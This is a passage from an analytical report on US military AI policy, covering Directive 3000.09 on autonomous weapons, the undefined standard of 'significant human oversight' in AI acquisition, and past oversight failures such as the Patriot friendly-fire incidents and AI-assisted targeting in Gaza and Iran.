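Suppose a crew fires such a missile at a warship beyond the horizon. Minutes later, the missile's seeker switches on, finds a ship and attacks it without anyone checking that it is the right one. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew relied on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. That probability may be very high on an empty ocean but much lower in a busy strait, even with the best available tactics, and the directive sets no minimum.

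The reliance on intended use creates a similar problem. The Turkish company STM says a human operator fully performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. But a 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Just Security notes that some analysts therefore considered it fully autonomous, which STM disputes. If an American office bought such a drone for operator-controlled strikes only, it could call the drone semi-autonomous and skip the senior review.

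The directive addresses Gubrud's objection by requiring commanders to use each weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. This rule would forbid the use that analysts suspected in Libya. However, the safeguard then depends on how people behave in the field, whereas a senior review would have examined the drone's abilities before anyone deployed it.

Human rights groups want more than a better rule for classifying weapons. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which studied the 2023 text with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of adequately controlling them. The directive bans no category of autonomous weapon. It sets out an approval process, so its restraining effect depends on how often officials refuse approval.

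Software may be a larger gap. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile, even though the software commanding it may soon choose the targets. The paper proposes covering any "agent", in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Because this wording depends on what a system can do, intended use would also matter less. A program that only recommends targets to an officer would still not be an autonomous weapon under that wording, although the paper also proposes that the directive apply to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

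### What is known about the reviews

According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service found in 2019, seven years after the rule's first version, that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" senior review. Some weapons may still have needed one, since a review could have taken place in secret or a program could have wrongly decided that it was exempt.

At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same answer that September. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that senior officials still had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. It added that US policy does not prohibit them, contrary to some news reports.

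Congress may know more, because the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The next year's act requires the report to cover legal reviews too, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

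Because of this secrecy, a program manager who wants to know what "appropriate" meant for the last weapon has no public decisions to read. By contrast, judges who decide what a "reasonable" speed is publish their reasons, and drivers' lawyers can learn from them. Only the services and defense agencies may request the working group's advice, so a small company designing a weapon before it has a military customer cannot ask for it.

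### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026, a Defense Department official described the policy much more simply, saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The directive does not require a person in the loop. It provides a process for approving autonomous weapons, which would have nothing to approve if every weapon needed a person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the human judgment requirement does not mean a human is in the loop. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which "can then operate autonomously".

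Military officers have made the same mistake. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defenses against drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong."

The 2026 statement could be accurate if the "loop" includes the decision to deploy. The official also said a human would be in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and deploying a weapon is surely one of those. But by that definition, a C-RAM on automatic has a human in the loop because somebody switched it on, and so does any weapon that a person launches. Most people will take the phrase to mean that someone approves each strike. That misunderstanding matters to companies too. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was in dispute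 with the Pentagon that year partly over the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons.

### Who can waive the review

In cases of "urgent military need", any official who conducts senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirement. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver may last.

A waiver removes the review in which senior officials outside the program verify that it has met its duties to test the weapon, review its legality and design it for appropriate levels of human judgment. Those duties still apply, because they are in other parts of the directive.

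Section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). It must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. Congress therefore learns of a waiver after the decision, possibly when the weapon is already in use, and the section gives Congress no veto.

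The duty to notify Congress of waivers will still apply if the directive is rewritten, because the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* extends it to "any successor directive". But if a new directive exempted more weapons, programs would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices. An earlier law, the defense act for fiscal year 2024, would then matter more, because it requires the Secretary to tell the committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

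### The update due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, the White House gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated directive. No update was publicly known as of December 2, 2026, so the January 2023 text is apparently still in force. The Pentagon could have changed the directive without announcing it, because the law requires it to notify the committees but not the public.

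Under the president's instructions, the update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep the phrase, define it or drop it.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) feared that weaker testing or less human judgment could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also warned that adversaries might provoke such incidents to get allies to close their bases and airspace to American forces. None of his six questions to Hegseth was about what "appropriate" should mean.

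Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current version was meant to adapt to new technology and that the military could be trusted to want reliable weapons, but he still thought Congress should legislate the human role in decisions about force. A Senate panel has since approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

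NSPM-11 also orders a yearly review of the directive. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new technology can make an AI policy outdated within six months, so annual review makes sense. Annual reviews also make planning harder, because a program that enters formal development under the 2023 text may reach its fielding review several years later under different rules. The memorandum does not settle whether the earlier approval would still count.

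## A program office buying an AI targeting aid

A program manager may have to decide whether a system is AI and whether people supervise it well enough. The phrase "significant human oversight" offers little help with either decision. Dalton accepts that a definition without thresholds may give the Pentagon flexibility, but argues that it "undermines clarity for program managers, acquisition officials, and external stakeholders". He adds that the definition's five parts overlap, which may leave staff unsure which one governs an unusual case, and that terms like "cognitive architectures" require a background in AI that many of them lack.

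Dalton also sees advantages in a broad definition. The senior official for AI can oversee very different projects without first arguing over whether each one fits it. A broad definition also supports funding requests across many programs and leaves room for new techniques, which matters to a department that plans decades ahead. Most of these advantages go to people who manage the whole portfolio, while the manager of a single program needs one answer and has to defend it to a superior who may read the definition differently.

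Dalton once led strategic planning at a Navy laboratory, so he knows the people he describes. But he gives no example of a program that the vagueness delayed or misdirected.

### An invented program as a test of the rules

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an imaginary AI program through the Pentagon's real procedures to find gaps in the instructions. They used the Software Acquisition Pathway, a 2020 process that the department now requires for programs that consist mainly of software. The study covers only the planning phase, in which an office writes its strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. In the execution phase, the office builds and delivers the software in short cycles.

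The imaginary program, "Targeting AI", combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to an operator, who makes the final decision. It must run on computers near the front, often with a poor network connection or none. Lugo and Davis based it partly on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find possible targets in imagery.

The control is a hypothetical flight-planning program that does not learn. It calculates fuel-efficient routes from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions, and planners check each route before it goes to a crew. Both programs go through the same pathway, so a gap that affects only the targeting program probably comes from its use of AI rather than general looseness in the rules.

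Lugo and Davis followed both programs through five "episodes", chosen from ten candidates, and graded the guidance for the targeting program in each as "explicit", "partial" or "absent". Explicit guidance gives a direct order, assigns a role, sets a trigger for a decision or specifies what a document must contain. Partial guidance is relevant but too vague for offices to apply consistently. "Absent" means the office gets no meaningful guidance.

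| Episode | Grade for the targeting program | What the guidance lacks | Flight-planning control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining data and the rights to it | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin, labeling and versions of training data | Generally sufficient, because known organizations own and update the data |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the office finds the separate guidance on AI testing | Generally sufficient |
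| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to the data and model behind it | Generally sufficient, with ordinary version control |
| Support after fielding | Partial | Triggers for retraining the model and approving it again | Sufficient |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document, review or standard for decisions | Generally sufficient, because planners can check the results |

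No item was rated "absent". The department has published a good deal on human oversight, including its ethical principles for AI and a 2022 strategy that calls for accountability, limits on use and human control. But the pathway makes none of this a required step. It does not require an oversight plan, and it has no fixed way to verify, before a program leaves the planning phase, that the operator will be able to override the system. Lugo and Davis warn that an office could therefore field a targeting system without documented limits on its use or an explicit way to override it.

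The flight planner doesn't have this problem because its logic is transparent. A user who doubts a route can check it against the known fuel, weight and weather. The operator of the targeting system has to judge recommendations that are only probably right and notice when the system is working outside the conditions its designers expected.

This result concerns the adequacy of the operator's role, which the office has no standard for judging. "Targeting AI" learns from data, so it is AI under Section 238(g) whatever its operator does.

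Because both programs are imaginary, the study cannot show how real offices cope. Experienced managers may write good oversight plans without being told to. The grades are also a matter of judgment, and the author with experience in defense acquisition assigned them all. The paper acknowledges that there is therefore no measure of whether a second analyst would have agreed.

The grade for testing is the most open to dispute. Testing received "explicit" because detailed guidance on AI testing exists outside the pathway's core documents, but human oversight received only "partial" even though such guidance exists for it too. The difference is defensible, since the test guidance covers specific measurements and the ethics guidance mostly states principles. Another analyst could still have marked both as partial.

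The study's list of governing documents also omits Directive 3000.09. Adding it would probably not have raised the grade for oversight, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them.

### The guidance that buyers were waiting for

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed buyers and found that neither the Pentagon nor any military service had issued guidance on acquiring AI. An Army official told GAO that commands could therefore buy AI however they chose, which made it harder to fit AI into the existing acquisition pathways. Marine Corps officials looked to other services for lessons, and Space Force officials borrowed from the Air Force. The Air Force had written a guidebook with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it was only an informal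 resource.

The Pentagon's acquisition office had been adapting the Software Acquisition Pathway for AI. One of its officials said that when the department created the office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer, work on department-wide guidance paused until the new office had a clear plan.

GAO recommended that the department issue guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own versions. The department agreed to all four recommendations in 2023. GAO still lists the one to the department as partially addressed and the other three as open, and its latest status notes date from May 2025. By then the AI office had drafted a "decision aid" for internal review. The Navy and the Air Force had said they would act after the AI office issued its strategy. The office had published an AI adoption strategy in November 2023, so they were presumably waiting for a different document.

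The gap was still there in April 2026, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, wrote the paper for program managers and proposed a binding, department-wide instruction on AI acquisition.

Margaret Palmieri, then deputy chief of the AI office, doubted that the department needed such guidance. In GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Rethinks Adopting Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance*, she said her office did not want to "over-centralize" because the department was so large and diverse. Her concern is reasonable, since a rule that suits a chatbot could be useless for a missile. But leaving decisions to individual offices works best when they know what they are free to decide, and the officials GAO interviewed mostly wanted more direction.

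GAO's audit does not address how much oversight is "significant". The auditors avoided the problem by using "AI" to mean machine learning. Later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) described AI systems, "as defined in federal statute", as systems that continuously learn from experience. This description matches the learning test in Section 238(g) but omits the oversight test. The audits are therefore good evidence that buyers lacked guidance in general, but only indirect evidence about the phrase "significant human oversight".

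### Two managers label the same aid

Suppose two Army program managers, Hall and Ortega, are buying identical targeting aids for armored vehicles. A thermal camera and radar pick up 40 objects. Software ranks them by size, heat and speed, using rules that engineers wrote, and shows the top three to the gunner, who decides whether to fire. The managers, their choices and the consequences are invented, but the rules and audits they face are real. The Army is buying a targeting aid called Cyclops for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle. Unlike the aid in this example, Cyclops uses computer vision.

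Hall decides that his aid is not AI under Section 238(g). It does not learn, and the gunner approves every shot, which he considers significant oversight. Ortega agrees that the aid does not learn, but she looks at how it reduces 40 objects to three. Nobody supervises that step, because the gunner never sees the other 37. On her reading, the aid sorts objects "without significant human oversight" and is AI. Either manager's reading fits the statute, which does not specify which task people have to oversee.

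Ortega can also cite the Pentagon's own definition of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the department's AI steering group approved the definition in the 2018 AI strategy in a memorandum of March 4, 2020. Under that definition, a machine has AI if it can do tasks that "normally require human intelligence". Picking out a tank on a thermal image normally requires human intelligence. Hall could answer that arithmetic does too, and that a statute takes precedence over a strategy document.

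The department's own definition has no oversight clause, but it did not produce consistency either. GAO surveyed 39 organizations across the department and found no consistent definition of AI and no consistent way to identify or track AI projects. A precise threshold for "significant" would therefore settle the argument between Hall and Ortega but would not make the department's inventories reliable.

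The AI office issued a memorandum on common terminology in September 2023, and GAO closed its recommendation on the subject. More than two years later, Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) was still comparing several definitions, including the one in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), the department's own, and one from the Federal Aviation Administration.

The label affects who can find the project. The defense budget has no separate line for AI. In April 2021, the Pentagon gave Congress an inventory of 685 accounts that included AI work, but the inventory left out classified projects and anything paid for with operations and maintenance funds. The department's rules for reporting information technology spending also exempted software embedded in weapons, because such software is hard to identify in the budget.

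Hall's aid could therefore appear in the accounts only as part of a vehicle. That saves him paperwork, but another office may pay for the same aid without knowing his exists. Courtney describes this risk in the Army, where the office responsible for a vehicle usually also manages its targeting aid, and offices may develop redundant or incompatible versions. Ortega's aid is easier to find, but she spends part of each year answering questions about it.

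She may also struggle to staff the project. A separate GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), found that the Pentagon could not fully identify which of its people worked on AI or which jobs required AI skills.

### AI washing and the opposite temptation

Ortega has a sensible argument for her label, but the money and prestige attached to AI also give her a motive for "AI washing". Dalton's examples come from consumer products, such as smart appliances that companies advertise as "powered by AI" although they use fairly simple algorithms. He considers the risk substantial in defense too, because the definition is so broad that the claim is hard to refute, but he does not name a military program that has done it.

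Lugo and Davis report that the Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025 and had a $13.4 billion portfolio for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026. Only the second figure includes autonomy, so the growth in AI spending alone must be smaller than the difference between the two.

A January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, adds to the pressure. According to Courtney, it orders a review of funding for exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". A commander who plans to use Hall's aid in an exercise would much prefer Ortega's label.

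If offices relabel simple software as AI, they use money meant for new technology to buy old technology. Specialist testers spend their time on three ranking rules that an ordinary engineer could check in an afternoon, and Congress gets an inflated count of AI projects.

Hall, by contrast, is tempted to avoid the AI label. His funding comes with the vehicle, so the label would bring him little besides extra tests. He can write in the program's description that "the gunner approves every engagement" and call this significant oversight without changing the gunner's screen, training or time to decide.

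An office's incentives suggest it would do this, but neither Dalton nor GAO documents a case. Hall also could not use the argument for an aid that learns. AI washing is probably the more common temptation, because AI currently attracts so much money. But Hall's argument is worse for safety, because it uses a claim about human oversight to avoid tests that might show whether the oversight works.

### Choosing the reviews

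A system labeled as AI is subject to particular tests. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of "AI-enabled and autonomous systems", which checks whether a system works in realistic use. Courtney reports that the manual requires test data independent of the contractor's training data, and a process for detecting and responding to changes in performance after fielding.

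Ortega plans for these tests. Hall argues that his aid is neither AI nor autonomous, and he relies on the vehicle's ordinary test plan. Neither Ortega nor Hall expects the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons, because the gunner selects the targets.

Ortega may waste some of her money making her test data independent of the training data, because an aid with fixed rules has no training data. Hall's plan is cheaper unless his decision authority, the official who approves the program's next stage, later agrees with Ortega. Hall would then have to arrange new trials after the vehicle's test range and crews had moved on to other work.

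The Department of Defense's testers have warned about that kind of delay. Their guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls early tests of human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" critical for avoiding "costly rework". People have calibrated trust when they rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies.

Hall could test how gunners use the aid and still deny that it is AI. This would be his best choice, because gunners can trust a bad ranking too much whether it comes from fixed rules or a neural network.

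However, both managers are under pressure to do less. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Hegseth says barriers in testing and contracting now count as "operational risks". He has set up a team that can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. If Ortega adds an oversight review on her own initiative, the team could presumably waive it, and she would have no official minimum to defend it with.

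### Writing requirements and contract terms

In the second year, the vendor replaces the ranking rules with a neural network. Both aids are now AI under the learning test, and the oversight phrase no longer affects their label. The managers still have to tell the vendor what the gunner must be able to do.

Hall copies the statute and requires the aid to operate "with significant human oversight". The vendor responds by adding a button marked "confirm". Ortega requires the aid to show the gunner an image of each target and the reason for its rank, and to let the gunner restore any object the aid discarded. Ortega's version costs more and arrives four months later than Hall's.

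Hall's gunners then complain that they cannot tell why the aid ranks one vehicle above another. Hall can ask for changes, but he has to pay for them because the vendor has arguably delivered what the contract required.

Project Maven had a similar problem with requirements in general, although GAO does not mention oversight in its account. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven, told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements in order to get new capabilities quickly. The officials found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts.

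More familiar terms would not necessarily help Hall. One company told GAO in 2023 that AI could detect a threat while a "human on the loop" would "confirm and enable the response". But a person who has to enable the response is usually called a human *in* the loop. A contract that asks for a human "on the loop" could therefore produce either a system that fires only after the gunner approves or one that fires unless she stops it.

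The choice of contract can also limit what a manager may ask for later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract because a new contract would have taken too long. Its officials told GAO they could not require the vendor to test improvements after the award because the existing terms did not allow it. If Hall saves time in the same way, he may be unable to demand new trials with gunners after a software update.

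Small changes become expensive across a fleet. For its XM-30 program, the Army rejected a proposed price of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI targeting licenses, or more than $500 million a year in total. An oversight feature that added one percent to that total would cost about $5 million a year, so Ortega would need a good reason for each item on her list.

### Setting pass marks for tests

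If Hall and Ortega now want to test whether the gunner's oversight works, they have few standard measures to choose from. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says the department's models and measures for human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests of AI do not yet exist.

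Hall checks whether gunners can reject a recommendation. Ten gunners press the reject button, it works each time, and the aid passes. Ortega's testers secretly insert wrong recommendations, such as a friendly truck marked as an enemy vehicle, and count how many the gunners reject before firing.

The same crew can get very different results on the two tests. If the aid were wrong in 50 of every 1,000 recommendations, gunners who caught 60 percent of the errors would let 20 through, while gunners who caught 90 percent would let five through. Both groups would pass Hall's test, because all of them can press the button.

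Ortega has to choose her own pass mark, and a stricter one needs more trials. Suppose she wants to be 95 percent confident that gunners catch at least a share *p* of the errors, and she allows no misses in the test. If the trials are independent, she needs the smallest number *n* for which *p* multiplied by itself *n* times is no more than 0.05:

*pⁿ* ≤ 0.05

| Share of errors that gunners must catch | Trials needed, with no misses |
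|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 |
| 95 percent | 59 |
| 99 percent | 299 |

Moving from 90 to 99 percent takes about ten times as many trials, and each trial needs a crew, a vehicle and time on a range. Another office could reasonably stop at 90 percent and spend the money on training.

A high pass mark could also do harm. If gunners fire at more friendly trucks without the aid than with it, rejecting the aid because crews caught only 85 percent of its errors would lead to more friendly fire. So Ortega also needs to test crews without the aid, which adds to the cost.

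The military services may disagree about evidence in the same way. According to Courtney, each service's test authority sets its own thresholds for sufficient evidence, including sample sizes and accepted statistical methods. An aircraft engine monitoring tool certified by the Air Force would need a full, separate evaluation before the Navy could use it on similar ship turbines. If the Marine Corps wanted Ortega's targeting aid, it could ask her to repeat the evaluation.

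### Seeking approval

Both managers take their results to their decision authorities. Lugo and Davis found that the Software Acquisition Pathway has no review gate or standard criterion for human oversight, so the outcome depends largely on the official. One official may accept Hall's button as proof that a human is in control, while another may ask how often gunners notice when the aid is wrong. Hall would have no answer to that question and would have to organize the trials he skipped, which would delay the vehicles.

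Ortega might not do better. Her decision authority may support the January 2026 memorandum, which treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". That official could ask why she spent months on 299 trials that no rule required. A published threshold would protect her from this complaint, and with one, Hall would have known the requirement before he signed his contract.

Two proposals would make approvals more consistent. Lugo and Davis want a branch of the pathway for AI programs, whose planning documents would have to cover oversight. Courtney proposes three levels of certification, from a 72-hour process for low-risk software such as chatbots to a full evaluation under joint authority for targeting. Under the first, Hall would have to write something about oversight, but he could still write that the gunner approves every shot. Under the second, he would face the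 strictest level, and someone would still have to set a pass mark for the gunners.

Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance and testing procedures. Courtney expects it by June 2027, which he considers too late for the department's current priority projects. In the meantime, managers could learn from each other's decisions, but GAO found that the Pentagon's policies as of September 2025 did not require offices to record lessons from AI purchases. The department has agreed to change this, but until it does, the next manager to buy a targeting aid may not find out what pass mark Ortega chose or why.

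## Operators who are present but have little time or information

Hall's ten gunners could all press the reject button, and he took that as proof of human control. The US Army had similar confidence in the crews of its Patriot air defense missiles before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the invasion, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew, although trained operators were on duty both times.

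### The Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its computer classifies them. An operator has to authorize each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator halts it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a Cold War system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced Iraqi ballistic missiles that came too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. Once a crew switched to automatic, it had few ways to influence the computer's decisions short of stopping them.

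### What the Tornado's killers saw

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, the Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, in line with their rules for self-defense.

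The Tornado's reply system had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were meant to cover missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

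US investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Section 238(g) did not exist in 2003, but this crew's oversight could have passed as "significant" whether the test was attention, the power to stop the system or approval of each shot. They were watching the screen, had time to hold fire and decided to launch. Their oversight was still inadequate because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were overseeing.

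### A second look that failed

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The director had forgotten, or never knew, that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F-18 while searching for the false missile.

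An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit. The commanders had added a layer of human oversight, and it failed because the person providing it misunderstood what the order would do.

### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. It blamed the friendly fire partly on the identification system, which had also performed poorly in training exercises, and partly on weak links between air defense units. It also found Patriot's operating procedures "largely automatic". That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy ballistic missiles to engage and about 41,000 coalition flights.

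When flights far outnumber engagements, even a very rare error can account for a large share of the shots. US batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But they fired on only 11 targets, so 18 percent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. Operators who hear that the system almost never mistakes a friend for an enemy may not realize how little they can infer from that about the target now on the screen.

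Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had revealed the classification errors to the Army, but the information never reached operators' training, which emphasized rote drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the operators' skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

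The board wanted more operator involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. He considers it unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably, and he thinks close human control could be fatal in a mass missile attack. So he wants crews with much more expertise, who have learned from difficult cases when to doubt the computer.

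Hawley also describes an earlier term with the same problem as "significant human oversight". For roughly 20 years, systems like Patriot had been required to have "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems. Officials confidently said they met it, even when this meant little more than "having a warm body" at the controls.

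### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Patriot crews had to judge single targets in an emergency. Officers who review long lists of proposed targets may have more time in principle, but they can still have only seconds for each one.

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call alleged that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for assassination. Their reporter had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Common Dreams. One source said that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to check that the person was male (passage reproduced by Longreads, 2024). The officers knew that about 10 percent of the system's markings were errors. According to Ynet, that figure comes from an intelligence unit that checked a random sample and concluded that Lavender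 was 90 percent accurate.

UPI (2024) cites a Guardian report that the database had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of those markings were wrong, although a marking did not always lead to a strike. Checking whether a target was male would catch an error only when the system had marked a woman. It could not catch one of the known errors, which was marking men who had only a loose connection to a militant group.

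At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, a little more than a month's work. At ten minutes per name, 30 officers could do it in the same time. An army at war can probably find 30 officers, so if the allegation is true, the checks were short because of choices about staffing and pace, not technical necessity.

Israel's military, the IDF, denied to The Guardian that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people confirmed as lawful targets. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and expected harm to civilians.

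The British defense think tank RUSI cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

The military and its critics disagree about what Lavender is, but they may both be right about the checks, because officers under pressure can reduce the independent examination a directive requires to 20 seconds. One officer told reporters that superiors were "always pressuring us" for more targets. Records of how long officers spent on each name, what they looked at and how many names they rejected would do much to settle the dispute.

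### American targeting in Iran

The US military first publicly linked Project Maven to particular strikes in early 2024. Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped find the targets, which included sites in Iraq, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty.

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, involved AI on a much larger scale. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month. The main tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System software, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications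 into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggested which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Each target may have been reviewed for longer than that, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare the first day's targets months ahead. But the war then continued at more than 400 targets a day, and planners are unlikely to have had months to study all of those.

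On the first morning, an apparent American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. It killed at least 175 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though a later UN count was 157. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But people working from old records had no obvious reason to question the target unless someone compared recent images with older ones, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

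AI's role in the Minab strike is still unclear. Semafor's sources blame people. In October 2026, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon began a fuller investigation in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*) but had not published it by October.

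Defense One takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. That may be true, but one strike cannot prove it, because the US military has made similar mistakes without AI. Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. An old map can mislead planners however slowly they work, but faster targeting is dangerous because more strikes can depend on old records before anyone has time to correct them.

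The Pentagon had also given up one means of correcting them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a program to reduce civilian harm, which had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack.

More automation might help in some cases. Some targeting experts want software to compare each proposed target with public services such as Google Maps and flag contradictions for a person to examine. Such a check could have flagged the school. But Maven's record is mixed. Pentagon data from 2024, quoted by Air Force Times, put its accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software may well have improved since. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early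 use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, though other changes in the campaign could also explain the increase.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

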